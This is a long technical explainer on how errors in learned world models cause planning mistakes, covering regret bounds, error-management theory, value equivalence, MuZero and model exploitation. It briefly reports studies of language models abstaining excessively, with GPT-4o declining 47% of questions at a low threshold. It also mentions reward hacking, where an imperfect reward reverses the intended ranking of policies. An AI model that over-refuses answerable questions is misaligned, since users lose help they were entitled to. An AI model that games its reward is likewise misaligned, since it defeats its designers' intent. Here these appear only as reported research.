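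In the first example, an agent chooses between two actions, each of which leads to either a good state worth c or a bad state worth nothing. Action a₀ leads to the good state with probability 1/2, which the model predicts correctly. Action a₁ leads there with probability 1/2 − ε/2, but the model predicts 1/2 + ε/2. The total variation distance between the model and the world is ε, which can be arbitrarily small. The agent still chooses a₁, because the model overestimates its value enough to place it cε/2 above a₀, and so loses cε/2 in expected value. With ε = 0.01 and c = 1, for example, the agent chooses a success rate of 0.495 over one of 0.50 because the model predicts 0.505 for a₁.

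The construction shows that an accuracy score can't guarantee the right ranking. It is sometimes also taken as a warning that no model is ever accurate enough to trust, but that doesn't follow, because the regret from a wrong ranking is cε/2, which shrinks along with the error. In the example, the regret is half a point in every hundred trials.

In the second construction, by contrast, a large error does no harm. The next state has two features, y and v, and the reward depends only on y. For example, y could be whether the parcel arrives and v the colour of the customer's door. The two actions produce y = 1 with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, and the model has both probabilities right. But v is always 0 in the world and always 1 in the model. The model therefore predicts only states that never occur, so the total variation is 1, the highest possible. Even so, the model gives the exact value of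 every policy, and the planner never makes a mistake. As with the irrelevant colour in Wang and colleagues' grid, the error would matter only if some reward came to depend on v.

A model can also be accurate enough for one comparison but not for another in the same task. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three actions. The first succeeds with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 3/4, while the second is known only to within ε/2 of 1/4. Replacing the first action with the third gains c/2 whatever the second's true probability is. Replacing the first with the second may gain or lose, and the model may be wrong about which. Zhu and colleagues conclude that we should compare a model's error with the advantage at stake in each choice, and they build a test for trusting a model on that basis.

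### When one outcome is a disaster

So far, the courier robot's worst outcome was a failed delivery. Now suppose the bridge sometimes destroys the robot, with a penalty of 20. The delivery rate by the bridge stays at 0.90, so the trips that destroy the robot are among the 10% that fail. If the probability of destruction is q, the expected value of the bridge is 0.90 − 20q, and that of the tunnel is still 0.80. The two are equal when 20q = 0.10, so the break-even risk is 0.005.

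Suppose the true risk is 0.01 but the model estimates it at 0.002. The model then predicts that the bridge is worth 0.86 when it is worth 0.70, so the robot takes the bridge and loses an average of 0.10 a trip. The probability is off by only 0.008, a tenth of the earlier 0.08 error about the bridge, which caused no loss.

The regret rule explains the difference once we convert both errors into values. The earlier error concerned an outcome worth 1, so it changed the predicted value by 0.08, less than the margin of 0.10. The error about destruction concerned an outcome worth 20, so it changed the predicted value by 0.16. As a rough guide, an error in an outcome's probability won't change the decision if it is smaller than the decision margin divided by the value at stake in that outcome.

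The usual measures of accuracy penalise the harmless one of these two errors more than the harmful one. Squared error penalises it a hundred times as heavily, and likelihood about three times as heavily. Lambert and colleagues found that likelihood could stay level while reward fell.

Ordinary experience is also a poor guide to a risk this small. If the true risk is 0.01, the robot has a 37% chance of making 100 crossings without an accident. To be 95% confident that the risk is below the break-even point, the designer would need about 600 crossings without an accident. If the risk is 0.01, the designer should expect to lose about six robots in that many crossings.

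Underestimating the bridge's risk can do far more harm than overestimating it. If the model estimates the risk at 0.30 when it is 0.01, the robot still correctly takes the tunnel despite this large error. Avoiding a perfectly safe bridge costs only 0.10 a trip, while crossing one with a true risk of 0.05 costs 0.90 a trip.

### False alarms and misses

Many decisions have this form: an agent sees signs of a possible danger and has to respond or carry on. If it responds and there is no danger, it has made a false alarm. If it carries on and the danger is real, it has made a miss. Let C(false alarm) and C(miss) be the extra costs of these mistakes compared with the right choice, and let p be the probability of danger. Responding has an expected extra cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and carrying on has one of p × C(miss). Responding is therefore better when

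p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the agent should respond whenever danger is more likely than not. If a miss is z times as harmful as a false alarm, the agent should respond whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + z). McKay and Efferson (2010) point out in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that this threshold falls fastest when z is small. Raising z from 1 to 4 lowers it from 0.50 to 0.20, while raising z from 4 to 99 lowers it only from 0.20 to 0.01. A moderate difference in harm is therefore enough to produce very lopsided behaviour.

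The evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses a slightly different version of the general formula in *The smoke detector principle* (2018). In his example, an animal hears a noise and may flee in case it is a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories whether or not a lion is there, and failing to flee from a real lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. The animal should flee if the probability of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%. The general formula gives the same threshold, because the extra loss from a miss is 10,000 minus the 100 calories that fleeing would have used, or 9,900. The courier's break-even risk has the same form: taking the tunnel costs 0.10 and losing the robot costs 20, so the risk is 0.10/20, or 0.005.

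At Nesse's threshold, 99 in 100 flights are false alarms, and the animal is still behaving as well as it can. The share of false alarms is smaller for noises that are more likely to be lions. Nesse uses the principle to explain why many of the body's defences, such as coughing, fever and anxiety, seem excessive. It also explains why doctors can often suppress these defences safely, and why doing so is occasionally disastrous, as when too much cough suppressant after surgery leads to pneumonia. Better information reduces false alarms without making the animal less safe.

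In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) proposed that natural selection built the same lopsidedness into human judgement. An agent that can't remove uncertainty can make one kind of mistake less often only by making the other more often. If one kind was consistently more harmful during human evolution, people should now lean towards the less harmful kind, even if that means making more mistakes overall.

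Haselton and Buss applied this to courtship. They predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit, because trusting a man who then left did more harm than doubting one who would have stayed. In a survey of 217 students, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while men rated it at 3.96. This fits the prediction, but there is no direct measure of intentions, so the survey only compares women's opinions with men's. The theory also predicts that men overestimate women's sexual interest. Men did rate it higher than women did, but they also gave higher ratings for men, which could equally reflect a general tendency to see more sexual interest in everyone.

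Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, found that researchers in several fields had independently reached the same conclusion: when one mistake does more harm than another, it can help to be biased toward the less harmful one. One model of foraging animals found a "zone of tolerance" in which animals benefit from overestimating the risk from predators, because the lost food matters less than the danger avoided. Johnson and colleagues argue that such biases should be the norm in animals, because hardly any two mistakes will have been equally harmful.

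### Does a cautious agent need a false belief?

McKay and Efferson object that the argument supports cautious behaviour but not yet false beliefs. In one of their examples, the actor George Clooney approaches a woman whenever he thinks the chance that she is interested is above 1%. If the true figure is 2% and he knows it, he will approach every woman he meets and be wrong 98% of the time. His behaviour looks wildly overconfident, but his belief is exactly right. He needs only a low threshold for acting, which ordinary decision theory already gives him.

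For one fixed decision, adding some amount to every estimate of danger produces the same choices as lowering the threshold by that amount. Similarly, the courier's designer could either correct the model's risk from 0.002 to 0.01 or keep that estimate and multiply the penalty by five. Either change lowers the bridge's predicted value to 0.70 and sends the robot through the tunnel.

The accurate belief has the advantage when the stakes vary. Suppose the designer makes the robot cautious by setting its risk estimate to 0.06, when the true risk is 0.01. This does no harm with ordinary parcels, because the tunnel is the right route anyway. But suppose the robot then has to carry a medicine worth 10. At the true risk, the bridge is worth 9 − 0.20 = 8.80 and the tunnel is worth 8, so the robot should take the bridge. The inflated estimate puts the bridge at 7.80, so the robot takes the tunnel and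 loses 0.80.

The objection fails when something prevents the agent from combining an accurate belief with the right threshold. McKay and Efferson suggest that the brain circuits needed for accurate probabilities may use too much energy. If an animal's estimate of when an approaching object will arrive is bound to be somewhat wrong, an early estimate is better than a late one. This also requires the decision rule to be fixed, because an animal that could adjust its rule could prepare earlier without changing its estimate.

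Johnson and colleagues add that a biased belief may take less time or fewer resources to produce than a careful calculation. It may also be easier to evolve, because selection works by small improvements and can't pass through a worse design to reach a better one. In a model of overconfidence they describe, biased contestants choose as well as a fully informed rational actor who applies a certain risk premium, but need much less information. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, agree that a biased belief can be optimal, but say that a theory of such biases may have to analyse how the mechanisms that produce behaviour constrain it.

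A designed system can have such constraints too. Suppose the courier's planner treats every loss greater than 5 as a loss of 5, and nobody can change this rule. Its break-even risk is then 0.02, so with the correct risk of 0.01 it takes the bridge and loses 0.10 a trip. If the model overestimates the risk as 0.04, the planner takes the tunnel. The overestimate is harmless with this planner, and correcting it would lower the return. But a bias that compensates for a fixed rule does so only when the possible losses are of certain sizes. Johnson and colleagues expect biases that evolved under past conditions to cause damage where those losses have since changed.

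It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has a biased belief or a low threshold for acting. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment by Wilke and Barrett, who asked people to predict hits and misses in a random sequence. Every correct guess paid the same, so people had no incentive to favour hits or misses. They guessed as if hits came in streaks. This doesn't prove that they believed in streaks, because every strategy earns the same on average in a random sequence, and even someone who knew it was random had no reason to guess differently.

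Researchers can ask a language model how confident it is and separately observe what it chooses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule with a threshold τ. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − τ, so it should answer only if p is greater than τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85.

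Language models often fail to adjust their choices in this way. When *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty stated in the prompt, the models' average score on difficult questions fell well below zero, although they could have scored zero by never answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews this work, including a test in which models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty. Applying the threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards improved the result. This supports McKay and Efferson, because it shows that the models' confidence contained useful information that they didn't use when choosing.

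In other tests, models responded somewhat to the stakes. In one, they declined more questions as the penalty rose, and they chose better when they could estimate their confidence and calculate the expected score in separate steps. In another, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%, which looks far too cautious. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) takes a more favourable view and estimates how much extra confidence offsets a higher threshold.

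One result in the review favours training caution into the model. At high penalties, models each trained for a single penalty did better than a threshold applied from outside, though a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. The outside threshold may have done worse because it depends on accurate confidence estimates. When the penalty is high, the threshold is close to certainty, so a small error in the estimate can decide whether the model answers.

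## What must a model get right to plan over many steps?

The regret rule starts from the value that the model predicts for each action, however the planner calculates it. In a long task, the planner predicts the state after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and so on to the end, adding up the rewards along the way. An error at one step carries over into later ones, so a model that is nearly right about each step can be badly wrong about the whole plan. But the planner needs only the total reward, so the model can leave out or distort anything that doesn't change that total.

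### Merging states

The simplest way for a model to leave something out is to treat several states as one, which researchers call *state abstraction*. Suppose a courier robot works in a building with ten rooms, and the state is the room it is in and which of five tunes the lobby radio is playing, for a total of 50 states. The tune doesn't affect the robot's movements or rewards, so a model with ten states, one for each room, leads to equally good plans.

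Sometimes the model can merge rooms too. Suppose two storerooms open onto the same corridor, and each attempt to leave either one loses 1 point and succeeds 90% of the time. The model can represent both as a single state called "storeroom". This merge satisfies bisimulation, a strict rule that requires every action to give the same immediate reward in both states and to lead to each merged state with the same probability.

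A looser rule requires only that each action has the same value in both states. For example, suppose one storeroom is equally likely to lead to a customer who pays 2 or a customer who pays nothing, while the other always leads to a customer who pays 1. Under bisimulation, these storerooms stay separate, but a planner that maximises the average return can merge them. The merge fails if the robot later has to collect a signature from the customer who pays 2. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman included both kinds of rule in a single theory of state abstraction.

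Merging states causes errors when they differ in something the task depends on. If the model has one state for both "corridor door locked" and "corridor door unlocked", it can at best predict the average chance of getting through. What happens next depends on an earlier event, such as the caretaker locking the door, that the merged state doesn't record.

### When can a wrong model replace the right one?

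Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a more general test of what a model may get wrong. It uses the value function of a policy π, which gives the expected return from each state s if the system follows π from there. Planners usually compute it by starting with a guess v and improving it repeatedly with the Bellman update,

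T_π v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

The average is over the actions that π takes in s and the next states s′ that the model predicts. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model.

For example, suppose the courier robot takes a ferry that arrives late with probability 0.5, on time with probability 0.3 and early with probability 0.2. These outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, so the trip is worth 0.7 on average. A model that gives the probabilities as 0.3, 0.7 and 0 is wrong about all three, and rules out early arrival, which happens on one trip in five on average. But the trip's average value under this model is still 0.7, as it is under any model in which the probability of arriving on time plus twice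 the probability of arriving early equals 0.7.

Another customer pays 1 for an early arrival and nothing otherwise. The trip is worth 0.2 for this customer, so the model must put the chance of an early arrival at 0.2. The first requirement then fixes the chance of arriving on time at 0.3, which leaves 0.5 for arriving late, so only the true probabilities satisfy both requirements.

The same thing happens in larger problems. Each new value function adds an equation that the model's probabilities must satisfy, and each new policy can extend those equations to more actions. If no policy in the set ever takes the ferry, the model can predict anything about it. Grimm and colleagues worked out how quickly this freedom disappears. With 10 states and 4 actions, a transition model has 360 probabilities that can vary freely. If four policies each always choose a different action, five value functions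 leave at most 200 probabilities free, provided that none of the functions is a weighted sum of the others. Ten such functions leave none free, so only the true transition model is acceptable. Worden similarly concluded that, for animals, each new kind of action makes more errors matter.

A model with limited capacity can't predict everything accurately, so it helps to devote that capacity to what the planner will use. Grimm and colleagues proved that the model with the highest likelihood may fail to be value equivalent even when a value-equivalent model of the same size exists, because maximizing likelihood trades off accuracy across all predictions, including those the planner never uses. In their experiments with size-restricted models on two small games and cart-pole, training for value equivalence led to better policies than training for likelihood, especially under the tightest restrictions.

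The definition collapses to a single model because it can include any function v, even one that isn't the value function of any policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) instead requires only that the model give the right value for each policy. Even when this requirement covers every possible policy, many inaccurate models usually still meet it, and the best policy in any of them is also the best policy in the real environment.

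One of their models predicts many diagonal moves in a grid of four connected rooms, where the agent can move only horizontally or vertically. The model still gives every policy the right value because the errors balance out. A planner could therefore use it without doing any worse, even though anyone who judged it by its predicted movements would reject it.

This result applies to only one reward function, so a task with different rewards could make the diagonal moves matter. It also requires the right value for every deterministic policy, which is a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. If training leaves out even one policy, and it is the only best one, the planner may miss it. Real tasks have too many policies to check them all.

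### MuZero and the policies it never tried

The best-known planner with a model of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero converts its observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. Another network estimates the value of each hidden state and gives each possible action a probability, called the policy prior. MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in the model and concentrates on actions with a high estimated value or a high prior.

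In training, MuZero runs its model for a few steps along a recorded game. It then adjusts its networks so that predicted rewards match the actual ones, predicted values match the later rewards plus an estimate from the search, and the prior matches the move probabilities from the search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this training neither reconstructs observations nor gives the hidden transitions a target of their own. MuZero's hidden state can therefore omit the background of an Atari screen, or represent a chess position in a way no person would recognise. MuZero still matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules of Go, chess and shogi.

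Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under some simplifying assumptions, MuZero's training reduces value errors only for the policy it is currently following. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies, so it doesn't cover MuZero. When they added training on values from MuZero's own past policies, its median score across 57 Atari games rose slightly.

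He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well MuZero's learned model predicts the results of policies other than its own. They trained 30 MuZero agents each on cart-pole and a spacecraft-landing game, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For MuZero's own policy, the predicted rewards were nearly exact over short horizons, but the errors grew as the horizon approached the 5 or 10 steps used in training. They then tested every possible sequence of eight moves in cart-pole and of four in the other games. The model predicted rewards less accurately for sequences that MuZero was less likely to play.

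Models from early in training also made large errors in cart-pole and the landing game when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were less noticeable in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much. Such errors limit how much planning can help, since a planner won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

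Finally, He and colleagues let the search run freely by replacing the policy prior with equal probabilities for all moves. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the learned value estimates with estimates from random play inside the model. This free search failed completely in the landing game and Breakout. In cart-pole it worked somewhat, but much worse than the same search with a perfect model. When they restored the prior, planning did better than the prior alone in cart-pole and the landing game, but not in Breakout.

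MuZero's policy prior keeps the search near moves that MuZero already favours, which are the moves its model predicts best. Errors about other moves do much less harm while the prior guides the search. He et al. speculate that MuZero succeeds less because planning finds new policies than because the model helps it represent values and policies.

These results come from small games, and the researchers warn against applying them to systems with additional training objectives. EfficientZero, for example, adds to MuZero what Murphy calls a self-prediction loss, which penalises the squared difference between the predicted and actual next hidden states. The researchers suspect that such objectives help a model generalise when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

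### The simulation lemma

A learned model is rarely exactly value equivalent to the environment, so we need to know how its remaining errors add up over a plan. The standard result on this is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on how agents should explore.

Suppose the same policy runs for H steps in the environment and in the model. Every reward lies between 0 and R, and the model predicts rewards correctly. Its transition probabilities may be wrong, but for every state and action their total variation distance from the true probabilities is at most e, which means the model misplaces at most a fraction e of the probability over next states.

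We can turn the model into the environment by correcting one step at a time. After step t, H − t steps remain, so any next state is worth between 0 and (H − t)R. Correcting step t moves at most e of the probability from some next states to others, so it changes the predicted return by at most e(H − t)R. Adding up the steps gives

|J − Ĵ| ≤ R·e·[(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1 + 0] = ½H(H − 1)·R·e

where J is the policy's true expected return and Ĵ is the predicted one. If each predicted reward could also be off by ε, the bound would grow by Hε.

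The bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because a longer task has more steps at which the model can err and more reward at stake at each of them. If R = 1 and e = 0.01, the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step. Over 10 steps, the predicted return can then be off by at most 0.45 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps, the bound is 49.5 out of 100. Beyond 201 steps, the bound exceeds the highest possible return and is no longer informative.

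This is the error in evaluating one policy, but a planner chooses among policies. As in the regret rule, it can lose up to the sum of the errors for the best policy and the chosen one. Its regret is therefore at most twice the bound, or 0.90 over 10 steps and 99 over 100 steps.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof overestimates the error because it counts the same probability as misplaced many times. Imagine running the model and the environment side by side, and matching them as closely as the probabilities allow. At each step, two runs that are still in the same state stay together with probability at least 1 − e, so they are still together after t steps with probability at least (1 − e)^t. A run that has already gone astray can't go astray again and add to the total. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error is then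 at most

H − [1 − (1 − e)^H] / e

For e = 0.01, this gives:

| Steps | Highest possible return | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

The improvement is negligible for short plans but large for long ones. With a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon, the original bound is γe/(1 − γ)² and the new one is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)). If γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the highest possible return is 100, the original bound is 99, and the new one is 49.7.

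Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches the new bound, so no one can tighten it without further assumptions. In the real environment, the agent earns 1 point at every step. In the model, it has a probability e at each step of entering a state where it stays forever and earns nothing. With e = 0.01, the true return over 100 steps is 100 and the predicted return is 63.4.

A false risk like this acts as an extra discount on later rewards. Suppose an agent can take 10 points now or 11 points after 20 steps, and the model wrongly includes a 1% risk of permanent breakdown per step. Under the model, the later reward is worth 11 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 9.0 points, so the planner takes the 10 points and gets 1 point less than it could have.

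### Why real errors are usually smaller

The worst case requires every step to have the largest allowed error and every error to replace the best possible future with the worst. Zhu and colleagues give an exact formula for the error in a policy's predicted return, which shows what happens otherwise:

J − Ĵ = Σ_t E[ (r − r̂) + Σ_{s′} (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) V̂_{t+1}(s′) ]

Here r̂ and P̂ are the model's reward and transition probabilities, and V̂_{t+1}(s′) is the return the model predicts from s′ onwards. The average is over the states the policy reaches and the actions it takes at step t in the real environment.

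According to the formula, a wrong next state matters only if the model gives it a different value from the correct next state. A model can therefore be completely wrong about an irrelevant feature without affecting its predicted returns. Errors also do less damage when an agent can recover. Suppose a wrong turn loses the courier robot at most 2 points, because it can always get back on course. The predicted returns from any two states then differ by at most 2, and with e = 0.01, the error over 100 steps is at most about 2 points instead of 49.5. The error also grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than the square of that number.

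By the same reasoning, a few steps can matter far more than the rest. In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as world models in 31 text-based tasks, such as washing clothes and forging keys. Performance depended mostly on whether the model got certain key steps right, and less on how many steps the task had. Both models are now old, but the finding fits the formula, which gives most weight to steps where success and failure lead to very different futures.

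Errors can also cancel out, because the formula adds them with their signs. Suppose each of 100 steps shifts the predicted return by 0.05. If every shift is upwards, the total error is 5. If each shift is independent and equally likely to be up or down, the typical total is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. Errors don't always cancel, though. A model that overestimates the grip of a robot's wheels will do so at every step, and a planner that searches through many plans tends to find those whose errors all raise the predicted return.

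States that a policy never reaches do not affect the formula's result. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the best path runs along the edge of a cliff. Errors about cells near that path matter more than errors about cells far from the cliff, because an agent rarely visits the distant cells while learning the task. They add that AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level while exploring less than 1% of the possible states.

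The states that matter for regret include those the best policy would visit, even if the agent never goes there. Suppose a robot's model has a wall across a short cut that is actually open. The robot always takes the long route, where the model's predictions may be perfect, so it never discovers the error and every trip takes longer than necessary.

Replanning can also keep prediction errors from building up. Suppose a robot ends each step one centimetre to the left of where its model predicts. If it follows a 100-step plan without checking its position, it finishes a metre off course. If it observes its position after every step and replans from there, the drift doesn't accumulate. But a new plan can't always undo an earlier mistake. If the model overestimates battery life, a robot on a long crossing may discover this only when it has too little charge to turn back.

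Zhu and colleagues prove that a planner that replans at every step can be guaranteed an expected return at least as high as that of a fixed reference policy, such as a cautious route that already works. At each step, the planner compares the predicted value of following the reference policy with that of taking another action first and then returning to the policy. The guarantee holds if the planner takes the other action only when its predicted value is higher by more than the possible errors in the two predictions combined.

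The guarantee is hard to use early in a long task if we have only the worst-case bound. With e = 0.01, R = 1 and 100 steps to go, each predicted value could be off by up to 49.5, so the planner could depart from the reference policy only if the predicted advantage exceeded 99 out of a possible 100. With ten steps to go, the predicted advantage would have to exceed only 0.90.

### How far ahead can a planner safely look?

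A designer can also use the bounds to work out how long a plan can be before the model becomes unreliable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses Lobel and Parr's result to derive a safe horizon for discounted tasks. Within that horizon, the model is free of a relaxed form of model exploitation. Model exploitation occurs when one policy does better than another in the world model but worse in the real environment.

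Suppose there is no discounting, each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the true returns of two policies differ by 1 point. The model is certain to rank the policies correctly if each predicted return is off by less than 0.5. With e = 0.01, Lobel and Parr's bound guarantees this for plans of up to 10 steps. With e = 0.001, the limit is 32 steps, so making the model ten times as accurate extends the guarantee to plans only about three times as long. If the robot can always recover from a wrong state while losing at most 2 points, the limits are 25 and 250 steps.

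Designers can also reduce long-run error without making single steps more accurate. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, study models that represent the world as a network of connected items, such as tools, routes and other agents. Their error bounds depend on the network's shape and on whether its connections change over time. In their experiments, both prediction error and planning regret rose with the horizon. They then changed the training to penalise inconsistency over many predicted steps and to give extra weight to critical items. This made long-range predictions more stable without reducing single-step accuracy.

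## Why does searching for the best plan find a model's errors?

Suppose a planner compares ten plans that are all worth exactly 10 points. The model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, so the model doesn't overestimate plans on average. But the planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which the model has usually overestimated. That prediction is 11.5 points on average. With 100 plans it rises to 12.5, and with 1,000 to 13.2, although the planner still gets 10 points every time.

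In this example the planner overestimates the value of its chosen plan, but this does no harm because every plan is equally good. It can do a lot of harm when the model predicts some plans more accurately than others. Suppose a robot has one familiar plan, which the model correctly values at 10, and many unfamiliar plans, each with a true value of 5. The model's errors on the unfamiliar plans have a standard deviation of 2. An unfamiliar plan scores higher than the familiar one only if the model overestimates it by more than 5 points, which happens for about one plan in 160.

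| Unfamiliar plans compared | Chance of choosing one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 46% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 5.0 |

The model is equally accurate in all three rows, and only the amount of searching differs. The regret rule still holds, because it depends on the error for the plan the planner chooses, and the search picks out a plan with a large error. A low average error over all plans is therefore a poor guide to the error for the chosen plan.

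Real errors are correlated across plans, because one mistake about physics can raise the predicted return of many similar plans. The planner has to find only one of them. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner trained inside a fixed world model to move a cube with a simulated robot arm. In the failures the researchers inspected, the arm had missed the cube, but the model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better search wouldn't have helped, because these grasps had a high predicted return.

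Errors like this are most likely where the model has little data. A system that keeps acting as it learns can correct some of them, because it tries the overestimated plan and gets a poor result. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns only from a fixed set of recordings, so it can't correct the model this way.

### Does every imperfect model misrank some policies?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation by comparing two transition models, which we can take to be the real one and the learned one. They are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

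J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

where J and Ĵ are again a policy's true and predicted expected returns. The definition depends on the task's rewards and on which policies we allow. It excludes ties, so a model that values two policies equally when one is better does not yet count as exploitable.

The paper's theorems leave out two cases. In one, all the policies have the same return under one of the models. In the other, both models rank the policies in the same order. The second case includes many inaccurate models, such as one that halves every difference in return.

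The first result covers non-stationary policies, which can use a different rule at each step. If we allow all of them, every remaining pair of models is exploitable. The proof blends two policies in varying proportions, so that the expected return changes linearly from one policy's return to the other's. Blending can turn a tie into a reversal. Suppose π is better than π′ in reality but they have equal returns in the model. If some policy has a lower return in the model, we can blend a small amount of it into π. The result is still better than π′ in reality but is now worse in the model. If no policy has a lower return in the model, we can instead blend a small amount of one with a higher return into π′.

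The main theorem applies to policies that use the same rule at every step and choose each action with some probability. It requires the set of allowed policies to contain an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy we can reach by changing its probabilities slightly. If some small change raises the real return and lowers the predicted one, then making that change and making the opposite change give two policies that the model ranks wrongly. Such errors are absent only if the real and predicted returns rise in exactly the same directions throughout the open set. The paper proves that the real and predicted returns must then rank all policies identically, even those outside the open set.

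The result also holds if we allow only policies within some fixed distance of the best return, or only nearly deterministic ones. Misranked pairs therefore exist even among good policies. But if we allow only policies whose real return is within 0.1 of the best, choosing the wrong one loses at most 0.1.

Limiting the planner to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety. The robot vacuum has only two routes, but it ranks them in the wrong order when its model puts the chance of a snag at 0.20. Finite lists differ from open sets in a more technical way, shown by work on *reward hacking*, where an imperfect reward function reverses the ranking given by the intended one. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues showed that for almost any finite list of policies, some reward function differs from the intended one without reversing the order of any pair. For example, it might treat two unequal policies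 as tied.

No such guarantee exists for transition models. The paper's counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns a reward at every step, another only in the first state, and the third never. Every possible transition model ranks them in that order, so none can misrank them. The counterexample shows only that we can't always find a model that ranks policies differently but is still safe. The paper leaves open which finite lists of policies allow such a model.

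### How much does a wrong ranking cost?

The theorem proves that the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but the planner may never choose either of them. Suppose a courier robot makes half its trips on dry days and half on wet days. Taking the bridge instead of the tunnel raises the chance of delivery by 0.10 on dry days and by 0.04 on wet days. The model's estimate of this increase is correct for dry days but is 0.05 for wet days.

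Policy A takes the bridge on half the dry days and half the wet days, and policy B takes it on 41% of the dry days and 70% of the wet days. Over 100 trips, A delivers 3.50 more parcels than always taking the tunnel, and B delivers 3.45 more. The model predicts gains of 3.75 for A and 3.80 for B, so it ranks them in the wrong order. But taking the bridge every day is the best policy both in reality and under the model. A planner that maximises the predicted return will choose that policy and lose nothing, so the wet-day error is harmless even though the model is exploitable.

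The paper's relaxed definition ignores small reversals. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if they disagree about a pair of policies and each model puts its preferred policy ahead by more than ε. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and that e is again the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted transition probabilities. The paper's Theorem 2 states that the models are not ε-exploitable, whatever policies we allow, as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

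H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/e ) ]

For ε = 1 and e = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. A discount factor of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps and would require e to be about 0.0001, meaning the model could misplace only 0.01% of the probability at any step.

This partly limits the planner's loss, but the definition alone doesn't limit it to ε. If the model predicts a higher return for the worse policy, but by less than ε, the pair doesn't count as ε-exploitable, even if choosing that policy loses much more than ε. The proof, however, shows that within the safe horizon every policy's predicted return is within ε of its true return, so by the regret rule the planner loses at most 2ε. With a safe horizon of 11 steps and ε = 1, that is 2 points out of a possible 11.

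The planner sometimes chooses the wrong policy. In the example that proves the formula can't be improved, an agent earns 1 point per step until it falls into a trap, where it stays forever. One action is safe, and the other has a 1% chance of leading to the trap. The model swaps the risks of the two actions, so the planner always picks the risky one and the agent earns 10 points instead of 11.

Most errors aren't placed so badly. The paper also compares pairs of models of a three-state task with a discount factor of 0.9, so the highest possible return is 10. The pair with the larger error had a much smaller reversal. Its e was 0.81, and the largest reversal among the policies tested was 0.66, while the theorem allowed for 8.79. The other pair had an e of 0.64 and a largest reversal of 4.35, while the theorem allowed for 8.52.

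A bigger practical problem is that e is the model's largest error over all states and actions. If the model is completely wrong about a single state and action absent from its training data, e is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, or two steps when ε = 1. Designers of learned models have therefore looked for ways to keep the planner close to the states and actions that the training data covers.

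### Short imagined runs

One remedy is to shorten the imagined runs, or rollouts. In 2019, many methods started each rollout at the beginning of the task, so the model had to predict far ahead to reach the later stages. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) instead started rollouts from states the system had actually visited, ran the model for only a few steps, and trained a policy on the results. They called this model-based policy optimization (MBPO).

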